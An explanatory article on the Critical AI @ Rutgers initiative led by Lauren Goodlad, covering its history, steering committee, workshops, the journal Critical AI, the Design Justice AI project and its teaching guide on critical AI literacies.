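# Critical AI @ Rutgers: the initiative chaired by Lauren Goodlad

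## How the initiative began and how it is run

Critical AI @ Rutgers is an initiative at Rutgers University in New Brunswick, New Jersey, that brings together humanities scholars, social scientists, and computer scientists to study artificial intelligence. A steering committee of Rutgers faculty and staff runs it. Lauren M. E. Goodlad, a professor of English and comparative literature, chairs the committee and edits the initiative's journal, *Critical AI*.

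The initiative's name comes from critical AI studies, which examines AI's history, assumptions, makers and social effects, chiefly with the methods of the humanities and social sciences. The literary scholars Raley and Rhee (2023) called this "a field in formation" in *Critical AI*, an essay for the journal *American Literature* that shares only its title with the Rutgers journal.

Much of the field's attention now goes to large language models (LLMs), which are statistical models trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the opening of a sentence, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might follow. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way. Generative AI is the broader category of systems that produce text, images or other media from patterns in their training data.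 Hype, a word in nearly everything Goodlad writes on the subject, means exaggerated claims about what AI does or will do, usually from people who benefit from them.

### A Victorianist and the statisticians

Goodlad earned an undergraduate degree in industrial and labor relations at Cornell and a doctorate in English at Columbia. According to the Rutgers Department of English's profile *Lauren M.E. Goodlad*, her two monographs are about Victorian literature and the Victorian state (2003) and realism in an age of empire (2015), and she has also co-edited books on goth subculture and the television series *Mad Men*. She taught at the University of Illinois until 2017 and directed its Unit for Criticism & Interpretive Theory, a center for humanities research, from 2008 to 2014. She therefore had experience running an interdisciplinary program well before she started one on AI.

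Lauren Goodlad was asked what drew her to the subject in a 2023 interview published by the Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences, *Humanities professor leads interdisciplinary effort*. She began by tracing linear regression to Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin who measured human bodies and coined the word "eugenics". In linear regression, a statistician finds the straight line that best fits a set of measurements and uses it to predict one quantity from another. Galton compared the heights of parents and their grown children, and found that very tall parents tended to have children closer to average height.

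The line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its starting height. GPT-3, the LLM that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion by Raley and Rhee's account, and these numbers describe a shape far more complicated than a line. But the two methods are related, because training an LLM also means adjusting numbers until predictions fit data. Goodlad's genealogy is a little compressed. The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares, the standard way of fitting such a line, in 1805 for use in calculating the orbits of comets. Galton contributed the name "regression" and the application to human heredity.

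Goodlad is more concerned with how statistics has been applied than with the mathematics itself. In *Putting Humanities in the Loop*, an August 2026 interview published by University of California Press, she described the nineteenth century as the period when people began to model human characteristics statistically and to rank people by supposed intelligence. That history doesn't determine how statistical methods can be used now; an epidemiologist can run a regression without ranking anyone. Goodlad relies at least as much on historical parallels. She compares the scraping of online text to the enclosure of common land, and today's technology companies to the monopolies in railroads, oil and steel. She also sees the present investment boom as a bubble of a kind familiar to readers of Dickens and Trollope.

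### From working group to initiative

The School of Arts and Sciences dated the group's formation to 2018, the year after Goodlad arrived at Rutgers. In 2018 she also spoke at a literary conference at the Australian National University in Canberra and explored common research interests with Katherine Bode, who studies how scholars should curate literary archives for computational analysis. The two later became partners in the initiative's first large project.

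The 2018 date is uncertain, though. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds humanities research, has published the narrative of that project's successful application, *Unboxing Artificial Intelligence*. Goodlad, the project's director, wrote there in about late 2020 of "ongoing efforts to assemble" the working group around January 2020, when she and Colin Jager, director of the Rutgers Center for Cultural Analysis, invited Bode to a public conversation about archives and data. By the time of the application, the group had "begun to organize events" and was building a website. Public lectures started on February 12, 2021, when the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science was still introducing Critical AI as "a new interdisciplinary initiative". The first conversations therefore probably took place in 2018, and the initiative probably became visible to outsiders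 in the winter of 2020–21.

An episode from January 2020 helps explain the initiative's emphasis on hype. Goodlad and Bode spoke that month at the convention of the Modern Language Association, the main professional body for literary scholars in the United States. According to the application, both were "struck by the misleading claims about human-level AI" that some panelists there conveyed. Wai Chee Dimock, the editor of the association's journal, then based a column on a Microsoft presentation at the convention. Dimock reported that AI "might render educated human beings superfluous" and cited a start-up founder who promised that AI would write better screenplays than people within five years. Goodlad seems to have been bothered that this appeared in her own discipline's leading journal and came from a colleague she called well-intentioned.

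The Rutgers Center for Cultural Analysis states on its *Critical AI* page that the group began as one of the center's working groups, but names no founder. Rutgers sources call Goodlad the group's chair or leader. On its page for *Critical AI*, Duke University Press lists her as "Editor in Chief and Cofounder" of the journal, not the group. According to the application, she assembled the group, which is good evidence even though it comes from her own side. Jager's role is less clear. His Rutgers Department of English profile lists him as director from 2019 to 2025, so if the group did form in 2018, it formed under another director.

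In spring 2022, Goodlad and Alex Guerrero, a moral philosopher on the steering committee, taught a graduate seminar in English and philosophy, *The Ethics & Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They assigned excerpts from the initiative's founding proposal for the first week (Goodlad and Guerrero 2022).

### What "critical" is supposed to mean

In the 2023 interview, Goodlad described the mission as bringing the humanities and interpretive social sciences "into dialogue with other AI researchers" to work together on AI's social, educational and environmental effects. She said that being "critical" means having the judgment to ask relevant questions and pursue them rigorously, and does not necessarily mean being negative or even skeptical. For instance, when a company promises progress, a critical researcher asks what kind of progress, for whom, and with what effects.

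The NEH application states the same aim more sharply. In it, Goodlad argued that AI research described as interdisciplinary is often the work of a group of technologists who have just added "a token philosopher, anthropologist, or literary critic" to supply ethical guardrails. She thought this got the problem backward, because many of AI's central difficulties already belong to the humanities, such as how to prepare a body of texts, how the meanings of words shift over time, and how racism or misogyny gets into a record.

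The project's title responds to critics who call AI a black box, meaning that nobody can see how it reaches its results. Goodlad objects that the metaphor invites a narrow remedy, in which a company makes its software explain itself and otherwise goes on as before. Her example was HireVue, a job-interview application that had assessed videos of more than a million job-seekers by facial movements, tone of voice and mannerisms. Even if HireVue explained every score, its scores would still depend on the assumption that a face reveals whether someone can do a job. To "unbox" AI, in her sense, is to examine that assumption, along with who collected the data, who labeled it and who profits. This is a good argument that explanation is not a complete remedy, but a weaker one against explanation itself, because a rejected applicant who can see how the software scored her has something to contest.

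Others in the field define criticality differently. For Raley and Rhee, it means working close to the technology, with enough practical skill to read code and enough history to know where it came from. Owen Leonard, a graduate researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, applies a stricter test of purpose. *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape* (Leonard, 2024) excludes the AI institutes of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science, on the ground that they study how AI can serve social good and never whether it can. Under that test, critical researchers must be free to conclude that people should distrust AI. Goodlad's 2023 definition allows that conclusion but does not require it.

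Goodlad's own conclusions have since become severe. In the 2026 interview, she called "AI" the technology industry's preferred label for marketing resource-hungry statistical models, built mostly on data that companies took without consent. She exempted pattern-finding in carefully chosen datasets, such as those used in climate science, radiology or drug development. Her views are consistent with the earlier definition of "critical", since discernment can lead to a harsh judgment. But a newcomer who encounters her views first might think that "critical" means hostile. The committee has not adopted these opinions as its position.

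### The committee and its hosts

Critical AI @ Rutgers is based at the Center for Cultural Analysis, a humanities center that supports lectures, seminars and working groups across departments. The initiative also lists affiliations with the Center for Cognitive Science, where psychologists, linguists, philosophers and others study the mind, and with the Rutgers Artificial Intelligence and Data Science (RAD) Collaboratory. The cognitive scientists have been partners since the first lectures. The RAD Collaboratory probably joined later, since the School of Arts and Sciences did not name it among the initiative's supporters in 2023.

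In August 2026 the committee's ex officio members, who sat on it because of the posts they held, were the director of the Center for Cultural Analysis, the two co-directors of the Center for Cognitive Science, and Camille Gagnier, the project manager and the journal's managing editor. Besides them and Goodlad, Critical AI @ Rutgers listed 18 members. An earlier version of the list, Critical AI @ Rutgers' *Steering Committee*, had 15. It is undated, but it lists Jager as the center's director, so it dates from 2025 or earlier. The two lists compare as follows by members' titles.

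| Field | Earlier list | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 3 | 3 |
| English | 0 | 2 |
| History, art history, art and design | 3 | 3 |
| Communication, law, anthropology, urban planning, higher education | 5 | 5 |
| Computer science and electrical engineering | 3 | 3 |
| Cell biology and neuroscience | 1 | 1 |
| Teaching and assessment | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 18 |

All 15 earlier members of the volunteer group stayed, and three people joined: Jager, who moved from his ex officio seat; Meredith McGill, another professor of English; and David Goldman, a director of teaching, learning and assessment. Nine of the 12 colleagues whom Goodlad named as committee members in the NEH application were on the 2026 list.

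Three of the 18 members work in computer science or electrical engineering. That is more than the token humanist Goodlad complains about, and all three are senior. David Pennock directs a Rutgers center for discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science, Anand Sarwate is a full professor, and Matthew Stone is a dean. But the roster shows only who agreed to be listed. It doesn't show who comes to meetings, who sets the agenda, or whether a computer scientist has ever changed an experiment because of something a historian said.

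Joint work is better evidence of collaboration between literature and computer science. Pennock moderated the first public lecture. Stone, who researches how computers process language, edited a two-part journal issue on LLMs with Goodlad in 2024. He is also the lead investigator on an NSF planning grant, which the Institute for the Study of Global Racial Justice, another Rutgers body, describes as research on design-oriented thinking in the teaching of college writing. The collaboration has produced concrete results, but much of it seems to depend on Stone. Leonard found a related weakness across the field, which is that projects bring together people from many disciplines but their publications can still keep each discipline's methods separate.

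Everyone on the committee that governs the initiative has a Rutgers post. Looking back in a 2026 article in *The International Journal of Literary Humanities*, Jager described the AI project as "an international network of scholars and activists" and as an example of scholarship that puts a community's knowledge and needs at its center. The network may well fit that description, but its governing body is an ordinary university committee.

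The NEH and Rutgers Global, the university's international office, sponsored the collaboration with Bode. The Mellon Foundation gave $250,000 for Design Justice AI, an international project that Goodlad led, according to UConn Today's *Design Justice AI Initiative Encourages International Collaboration on Emerging Questions*. *Lauren Goodlad*, a profile from the University of California's humanities research institute (UCHRI), also lists the NSF as a funder and reports that the federal government canceled an NEH grant in April 2025. The School of Arts and Sciences' humanities division has also helped fund the initiative.

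None of these funders is a technology company, which fits the application's objection that corporate fellowships treat humanists as "support players". However, Leonard observed that critical AI projects benefit from public excitement about AI, which helps bring in their grants, even though their credibility depends on AI being less revolutionary than its promoters claim.

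## Workshops, lectures, the journal and the blog

The Center for Cultural Analysis and the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science jointly ran five online events between February 12 and March 26, 2021, to introduce the initiative to the public. Meredith Whittaker gave the first lecture, "AI and Social Control". She had worked at Google for over a decade, helped lead labor organizing there, and co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry. In her abstract, she wrote that movements for justice had to go beyond corporate-sponsored ethics and adopt "more militant tactics".

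Two weeks later, Alex Guerrero and Matthew Stone interviewed Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist who builds language software for African languages. His suggested reading proposed ubuntu, the southern African idea that people become persons through their relations with others, as a framework for governing AI. The artist Mimi Onuoha closed the series with a conversation about her work on "a world made to fit the form of data".

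The other events were two panels of three speakers each. On the first, the law professor Michele Gilman described how automated decisions can shut poor people out of jobs, housing and schooling and leave them little legal recourse. Katina Michael, who studies technology and society, asked whether dreams of automation distract people from urgent global needs. Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist, used an Ian McEwan novel to argue that asking what makes a good AI system is the same as asking what makes a good human being. On the second panel, the anthropologist Dwaipayan Banerjee spoke on decolonizing computing, and Safiya Noble, known for her book on racist and sexist search results, wanted librarians and curators to lead reform of the technology sector. Lily Hu, then a doctoral candidate in applied mathematics and philosophy, argued that the usual debate over whether an algorithm's predictions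 are "objective" or "political" offers a false choice, since building an algorithm involves both empirical and political considerations.

### Thirteen meetings about data

Goodlad organized two workshop series with Katherine Bode and the artist Baden Pailthorpe as part of the collaboration with the Australian National University (ANU). Ethics of Data Curation ran for six meetings in autumn 2021. Curation here means choosing, cleaning and labeling the data that a system learns from. Data Ontologies followed with seven meetings in spring 2022, although the initiative's archive page, *Academic Year 2021-22 Events*, misprints the year as 2021. An ontology is an account of what exists, and every dataset contains one. For example, someone who includes a column for "enthusiasm" in a table of job interviews assumes that a camera can measure enthusiasm.

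| Date | Subject | Facilitators or guests |
|---|---|---|
| Oct. 7, 2021 | Large language models | Katherine Bode (literature), Matthew Stone (computer science) |
| Oct. 14 | Data journalism | Meredith Broussard (journalism) |
| Oct. 28 | Big data | Ella Barclay (design), Britt Paris (informatics) |
| Nov. 11 | Data as a relation between people | Salomé Viljoen (law) |
| Dec. 2 | Data justice | Sasha Costanza-Chock (design) |
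| Dec. 16 | Image datasets | Katrina Sluis (photography), Nicolas Malevé (visual art) |
| Feb. 10, 2022 | Reward and markets | Lauren Goodlad (literature), Caroline Schuster (anthropology) |
| Mar. 10 | Calculation and judgment | Katherine Bode (literature), Christopher Newfield (literature), Mark Sammons (language software) |
| Mar. 24 | Benchmarks | Emily Bender (linguistics) |
| Apr. 21 | An Indigenous artwork made from athletes' tracking data | Adam Goodes, Angie Abdilla, Baden Pailthorpe |
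| Apr. 28 | Personal data and hidden workers | Gavin Smith (sociology), Lori Moon (language software) |
| May 5 | The limits of code | Paola Ricaurte Quijano (media), Sean Silver (literature) |
| May 12 | Web scraping as art | Tega Brain, Sam Lavigne (art) |

Meetings usually began at 5:30 p.m. in New Brunswick, which was early the next morning in Canberra. The organizers normally assigned one or two texts in advance. At six of the 13 meetings, two or three facilitators from different fields led a discussion of the texts. At the other seven, guests presented their own work or answered questions about it. In the spring series, participants could register separately for a workshop discussion afterward. Anyone could attend for free until places ran out. The organizers later posted a recording and commissioned a blog post about the meeting.

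Three of the six facilitated discussions had a leader who worked on language software (Stone, Sammons or Moon). That is a reasonable mix for an initiative that complains about humanists being included as tokens, and technologists were sometimes in the minority. But the schedule included nobody from the companies then building the largest models, and the organizers had already taken a side on some of the questions. In its announcement of the first series, the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science listed among the problems with big models "the mistaken belief" that software like GPT-3 truly understands language. Researchers disagreed about that in 2021, so the announcement gave participants an answer before they had done the reading.

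### One evening in February 2022

Data Ontologies opened with *Reward Is Enough* (2021), a paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of the AI laboratory DeepMind. It appears to be the only main reading in either series that argued for a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes an action, observes what happens and receives a number called the reward. It adjusts its behavior to maximize the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. For rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the agent tries to maximize the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Nobody has to tell it that losing its queen is bad, because it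 loses more games when that happens.

Silver and his co-authors generalized from such cases. Researchers normally treat perception, memory, language and social intelligence as separate problems, each with its own goal. But a squirrel whose only reward is food has to recognize nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried things and deal with rivals to get much of it. A single simple reward in a complicated world therefore calls for many abilities. Silver and his co-authors inferred that a powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment would develop those abilities without anyone specifying them, and that general intelligence could emerge in the same way. Dickson (2021) summarized the argument in *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* as "the right reward is all you need".

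The inference is the weak step, because the squirrel example shows that an animal very good at collecting food must have these abilities, but not that a given learning method will find them in a reasonable time. The authors offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Dickson pointed to a tradeoff between the complexity of the environment and the design of the reward and the agent. A designer who can't practically let an agent learn in a world as rich as the squirrel's has to simplify the world or build more help into the reward or the agent. That help then accounts for some of the abilities that the reward was supposed to produce.

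In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) went further and denied that reward maximization can explain knowledge, language, imitation or even evolution. He called the hypothesis a "reductio ad lucrum", a reduction to profit. Laboratories have since made reinforcement learning a standard stage in training LLMs, which has greatly improved the models' mathematics and programming. But those models first train on enormous amounts of human writing, so their success doesn't show whether reward alone would have been enough.

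Goodlad and Schuster paired the paper with *Seeing Like a Market* (2017), by the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy. It describes how firms turn the data they collect on individuals into scores, such as credit scores, and use these to decide what to offer each person and at what price. Fourcade and Healy argued that a good score works as a form of capital, and that people come to see its effects as deserved because the score seems to record their own past conduct.

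Each text is about a number that stands in for something people value. Silver and his co-authors propose that pursuing the number could produce intelligence, while Fourcade and Healy worry about who sets it and what happens to people who score badly. Reading them together raises the question of who would choose the reward for a general intelligence. That is a good question whether or not the DeepMind hypothesis is right, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a reward could serve its owner's interests and still produce a very capable agent. Lee Vinsel, who works in science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, wrote the post about the session that Critical AI published on February 16.

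### Guests who disagreed

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, spoke about benchmarks at the third meeting of Data Ontologies. A benchmark is a set of test data and a method for scoring systems on it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a position paper Bender co-wrote with Raji, Denton and others, objects that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as measures of progress toward general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold arbitrary collections, and the museum fulfills its claim only by having a door to the outside.

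Meredith Martin, who directed Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, wrote the blog post about the talk. Martin (2022) explained in *AI off the Rails* that the problem is "construct validity", or whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. In one example, programs that classify irises and mushrooms have become very accurate without affecting botany or mycology, because researchers picked the task for its convenient dataset and no botanist had asked for it. Martin proposed her own, stricter rule that a machine learning result is meaningless unless it helps answer a question that someone outside the field cares about.

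Part of the post is now out of date. Martin treated a machine that could both play chess and write a poem as unlikely, but by the end of that year ChatGPT was writing poems on request. Current models also prove theorems and write software, so some of them satisfy her rule. The point about construct validity holds up better, since a high score is still evidence only of what the test measures.

She also acknowledged that literary scholars, linguists and social scientists had no common language for a response. She recalled a discussion the previous October in which one literary scholar was excited about machine-generated text and another was much more wary.

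The guests who followed disagreed about whether AGI was a worthwhile goal. Bender, in Martin's account, regarded the claim to generality as a central problem with pursuing it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, gave a lecture called "Toward a Foundation for Artificial General Intelligence" on November 29, 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He asked whether LLMs were an adequate basis for AGI and, if not, what would be a better one. In asking this, he treated AGI as worth building.

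In December, Vukosi Marivate, who holds a chair in data science at the University of Pretoria, described his efforts to make African languages "count" in language technology. His complaint was nearly the opposite of Bender's. Language systems worked best for English, especially North American English, and he wanted ones that worked for African languages too.

Four panelists discussed the future of human writing at a roundtable on February 16, 2023, shortly after New York City's schools banned ChatGPT. They were Sam Bowman, a New York University researcher then visiting the AI company Anthropic; Nasrin Mostafazadeh, an AI researcher who had co-founded a start-up; and two scholars of English and rhetoric, Kyle Booten and Liz Losh. According to Rutgers University's listing, half the panelists had ties to industry, which had not been true of the data workshops. Later that spring, the initiative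 held a panel on Victorian "artificial intelligence" and a workshop with the philosopher Jan-Christoph Heilinger on what is wrong with the current practice of AI ethics.

Attendance at these events is unknown. Martin wrote that the workshops reached "large audiences" but gave no number, and the initiative's event pages link to recordings but don't list attendance.

### The blog and the journal

The blog's event reports are by writers ranging from a Rutgers undergraduate, Nidhi Salian, to the organizers. Goodlad wrote about the first data meeting, where participants discussed the paper that compared LLMs to "stochastic parrots". Newfield reviewed the book whose discussion he had helped lead, and Atif Akin wrote up the session on web scraping after moderating it. These posts are useful records but not independent reviews. The blog also carries research, guest commentary and "sneak previews"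 of journal articles, and its site has a page called The AI Hype Report.

The previews get articles to readers sooner. By autumn 2023 the editors were posting pieces from an issue that came out in 2024. One of them, Conrad's *SNEAK PREVIEW*, proposed a bill of rights for students and teachers whose schools use AI. Chatbots were already in classrooms, and without the preview her readers would have waited most of a school year for the printed issue.

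The journal *Critical AI* began in October 2023 with a double issue, "Data Worlds", edited by Bode and Goodlad. Much of it grew out of the workshops. The Rutgers English Department listed among its contents an essay by Newfield, a manifesto on "scrapism" by Lavigne and an interview with Costanza-Chock, all participants in the meetings. Duke University Press, the publisher, recommends an essay by Malevé and Sluis, the guests of December 2021, as a model for new authors. Six of the nine speakers from the opening series, including Whittaker and Mhlambi, now sit on the journal's editorial or advisory boards, as do Bender, Marivate and Vinsel. This is the best evidence that the events had a lasting effect, though it shows an effect only on their speakers.

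Goodlad and Stone edited the next issue, the two-part "Beyond Chatbot-K". Its second part is dated 2024 but was probably late. Critical AI announced a "just-published issue" on social media on January 29, 2025, and was still preparing the next one that March. Goodlad and Stone also wrote a 2024 history of chatbots with Sammons, and Critical AI's guide for teachers cites it.

Issue 4.1 appeared in 2026. In September, the blog published *SNEAK PREVIEW* (Goodlad, 2026), a preview of the introduction to the October issue. The introduction discusses current events, including that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The editors have also started several ongoing series, on AI and religion, college writing, embodiment, and AI's "cultures of value".

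The journal limits articles to 8,000 words and requires them to make sense to readers in any discipline. It asks authors to discuss particular applications rather than "AI" in general, and they can put the term in quotation marks. Authors must disclose each use of an LLM, and the editors reject work that an LLM has substantially written. The editors also discourage long explanations of how a technology works and ask authors to refer readers to other publications instead. This spares regular readers repeated explanations of next-word prediction, but newcomers have to rely more on the author's word about the technology.

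Access is another difficulty for a journal whose stated mission includes encouraging "informed citizens". Each issue is free for the first few weeks. After that, readers need a subscription, which Duke University Press sells for $30, or access through a library that subscribes. Duke's page for the journal has no circulation or citation figures. The initiative's influence outside its own network is harder to document than its output.

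### Design justice in Pretoria and New Brunswick

From 2023 the initiative's largest project was Design Justice AI. Design justice is the principle that the communities affected by a technology should take part in designing it. They would help decide what to build and whether to build it at all, much earlier than the point at which companies often ask people to test a nearly finished product. Participants in the data workshops had read Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* (2020) in December 2021, including a chapter called "Nothing About Us Without Us", a slogan of the disability rights movement. The Design Justice Network, an organization that promotes these principles, inspired the project. RegNet, ANU's School of Regulation and Global Governance, described the project's goal as "not only to critique" AI but to envision systems that are safe, accountable and inclusive.

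UConn Today reported that the project would explore inclusive uses of generative AI "rather than rejecting generative AI outright", a milder position than Goodlad has since taken. Michael Lynch, a philosopher who led the University of Connecticut's part in the project, wanted to work out how people could use the technology "in a way that reflects our better selves".

The Mellon grant paid for an institute at the University of Pretoria from June 30 to July 13, 2024, with money for up to 20 scholars. Bode (2023), in *CFP*, invited applications from advanced graduate students and from researchers within 12 years of their doctorates. Organizers came from Rutgers, Pretoria, ANU, Connecticut and Wayne State University. According to RegNet's *Innovative approaches to AI ethics at the Global Humanities Institute*, Bode and Kate Henne led sessions on design justice, racial and gender equity and decolonizing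 AI. John Noel Viaña asked whether chatbots can and should provide mental health support, especially to people from racial and ethnic minorities. At a "Discotech", short for "discovering technology", local residents and scholars tried out tools together and talked about them.

Viaña said afterward that he had learned how generative AI could do social good and how some uses damage the environment and exploit workers in poorer countries. Henne called the two weeks "an amazing experience". She directs RegNet and helped organize the institute, so her praise is weak evidence of how well it went.

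Language was the strongest argument for holding the institute in South Africa. Stone explained in Rutgers University's *Alumnus Teamed Up With Rutgers Faculty to Ensure AI Is Accessible* that AI programs rely on data available in only a handful of languages, such as English, Chinese and Spanish. Marivate, the alumnus in the title, works on "low-resource" languages, which have little digital text. A model trained mostly on English has few examples to learn their grammar or vocabulary from.

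Design justice is practical here, though it often isn't elsewhere, because speakers of a language can collect texts, choose which tasks matter and adapt an existing model. No workshop in Pretoria could redesign ChatGPT, since a few companies decide how to train the biggest models. The speakers also face the questions about consent and ownership that the data workshops raised in 2021, because somebody has to own the new collection of texts, and a large company may want it.

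The follow-up, the *Critical AI Symposium*, took place at Rutgers on May 8, 2025. Marivate and Happy Buzaaba of Princeton reported on adapting LLMs to African languages, and two members of the Design Justice Network spoke about applying its principles inside and outside universities. A third panel covered subjects from Indigenous philosophies to Dostoevsky. On the last panel, the anthropologist Webb Keane joined Goodlad and Stone to discuss how anthropology and comparative literature might help test machine intelligence, a more constructive approach to benchmarks than that of the 2022 talk.

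The next day the group held its own "DiscoTECH," a free event open to families, in the university's art museum. The artist Molly Crabapple lectured on the future of art, and then student researchers, artists and musicians showed their work and answered visitors' questions for four hours.

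## Teaching about chatbots, and whether literacy is enough

Teaching was at first only a possible by-product of the initiative. In her application to the National Endowment for the Humanities, Goodlad listed joint courses as possible later plans for the collaboration with Australia, along with a conference and a white paper. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made teaching urgent. Students could now get a passable essay in seconds for free, and instructors who had never thought about language models needed a course policy on their use.

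Goodlad and Sharon Stoerger, of Rutgers' School of Communication and Information, drafted a guide for them, *Teaching Critical AI Literacies* (2023), with help from the university's AI advisory council and its office for teaching assessment. It has since become a shared online document with many co-authors, and Critical AI @ Rutgers keeps revising it. The details below come from the fall 2025 version.

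### Five literacies and six harms

Goodlad and Stoerger and their co-authors list five critical AI literacies. A student should be able to:

- tell the AI of science fiction from technologies that exist;
- explain what generative AI is, including how LLMs work, where the training data come from, what human labor the systems need and what harms they cause;
- separate hype from useful information about new technologies;
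- tell a chatbot from a search engine, and know the problems of using a chatbot for research;
- recognize the dangers of the ELIZA effect.

ELIZA was a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions, and some users responded as if it understood them. The guide says companies now try to get that response by having chatbots call themselves "I" and by selling them as companions or tutors.

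Unlike most programs that use the word "literacy", the initiative deliberately leaves skill at getting good results from a chatbot out of the five literacies.

The distinction between chatbots and search engines is the most outdated point. A search engine sends readers to pages that somebody wrote, which an LLM alone cannot do. But the big chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, and Google puts generated answers above its results. The writers acknowledge the confusion but still say that generative tools have "no means of reliably pointing to the sources" of their text. It would now be more useful to tell students that the links exist and that they have to open them, because a linked page may not support the sentence beside it.

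The guide covers the ELIZA effect and plagiarism separately. It then groups the other harms under six headings.

| Harm | An example from the guide |
|---|---|
| Bias | LLMs reproduce stereotypes about speakers of African American English that resemble those from before the civil rights movement |
| Copyright, consent and privacy | Meta trained an image generator on 1.1 billion public images from Facebook and Instagram |
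| Environmental damage | Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 |
| Exploited labor | Low-paid workers label data and review disturbing material |
| Misinformation | ChatGPT misidentified 134 news articles in a test with 200 responses, and signaled doubt only 15 times |
| Concentrated power | Technology companies lobby to weaken rules on transparency and accountability |

The guide's evidence is uneven: it cites research papers on bias but relies on journalism and advocacy reports for most of the other harms. It repeats an estimate that a ChatGPT query uses ten times the energy of a web search. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, slightly less than the 0.3 it reported for a search in 2009. The guide's figure for total data center demand is better supported, although the 4.4% covers everything data centers do, not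 just AI.

The writers also claim there is "no evidence" that generative AI makes workers more productive. This was too strong even in 2025, because Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond had found in 2023 that customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour.

The writers admit that researchers have only begun to measure the effects on learning. They cite a Pew survey in which just 6% of American public school teachers thought AI tools did more good than harm in schools, while 25% thought they did more harm than good. Most of the rest saw an even mix or weren't sure. About a year after ChatGPT came out, Pew asked teachers for their opinions but did not test what students had learned.

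### Policies, assignments and an exercise

The guide asks teachers to base their chatbot rules on what a course is supposed to teach, and doesn't call for a general ban. A computer science instructor might forbid chatbots in an introductory class, where students need to learn to write code, and allow them in an advanced one. The sample syllabus wording covers a full ban, a ban with an exception such as a week spent testing a model for bias, and general permission. Students who have permission must attach their prompts, the output and a reflection on the results. When an assignment requires a chatbot, the guide recommends offering an alternative to anyone who doesn't want to give a company their data.

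The advice on assignments includes moving short responses to a reading into the classroom, on paper. For a long essay, teachers can assign a detailed questionnaire before the draft and make it a significant part of the grade. They can also give less weight to grammar and more to specific quotations, because chatbots tended to write fluent generalities and invent quotations. Students can now paste in the reading and get real quotations, so grading for them offers less protection than it did. Oral exams and work in class have held up better because they don't rely on a particular weakness in the software.

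The writers advise against programs that claim to detect AI writing. These programs miss some AI writing and mistake some human writing for AI, and some wrongly flag people whose first language isn't English. The writers recommend that a teacher who suspects AI use meet the student and ask how they wrote the piece.

One exercise shows how this might work in a classroom. The teacher generates a summary of an assigned reading before class but doesn't show it to the students yet. Suppose the reading is Jonathan Swift's "A Modest Proposal" (1729), whose narrator recommends that poor Irish families sell their babies as food. Students first choose passages they find difficult or interesting. One might pick the line that puts the cost of nursing a beggar's child at about two shillings a year, "rags included", and the class can work out why those two words are so horrible.

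The teacher shows the summary only after that. It will probably be correct that Swift is satirizing the treatment of the Irish poor, and it will probably omit the rags. Students discuss what the summary includes, omits and gets wrong. They then compare it with the Wikipedia article, which has citations they can follow and a public record of who changed what.

The order matters because students who have already committed to their own reading can judge the summary against it. The exercise works even if the summary is flawless, since the class can still discuss why anyone would read the essay.

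### From the first symposium to the Duke talk

Critical AI @ Rutgers and Kathryn Conrad, an English professor at the University of Kansas, held an online symposium called "Critical AI Literacy in a Time of Chatbots" on October 6, 2023. The program lists writing teachers, a school technology specialist and Brian Merchant, a newspaper columnist who had written a book about the Luddites. Conrad spoke on the closing panel with Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute.

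Conrad's "A Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights for Education" adapts a White House document from 2022. Under her proposal, teachers would have a say in which AI systems their institution buys and would decide whether to use them in their own courses. Students would get clear rules and could ask questions about them without anyone assuming they had cheated. They could opt out of assignments that put their creative work at risk, appeal a false accusation, and find out when software was grading them.

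These rights are not binding unless a school adopts them. But unlike the five literacies, they set out what institutions should do as well as what students should understand. Conrad and Sean Kamperman also won $218,732 for an institute on critical AI literacy for humanities instructors, according to the University of Kansas' *KU English professors awarded NEH grant for 2025 AI, digital literacy institute*.

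Librarians were central to the next symposium, "Research in the Era of Generative AI", at Rutgers' Alexander Library on September 12, 2024. Jane Rosenzweig, of Harvard's writing center, and Luke Stark, who studies AI's social effects, opened it by discussing the future of undergraduate research. Leslie Allison and Tiffany DeRewal of Rowan University spoke on a panel about how people look for information. The guide cites their work on "friction", the effort of searching, comparing and following citations. They think that when a chatbot removes this effort, people find it harder to locate trustworthy sources and to know when they have found them.

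The initiative also ran workshops for instructors, repeating one in person in January 2025 "by popular demand". It called its two autumn 2025 workshops, on September 29 and October 3, "troubleshooting" workshops, which suggests that teachers had specific problems by then. The January 2026 version of a companion guide for students gives instructors a way to start a class discussion.

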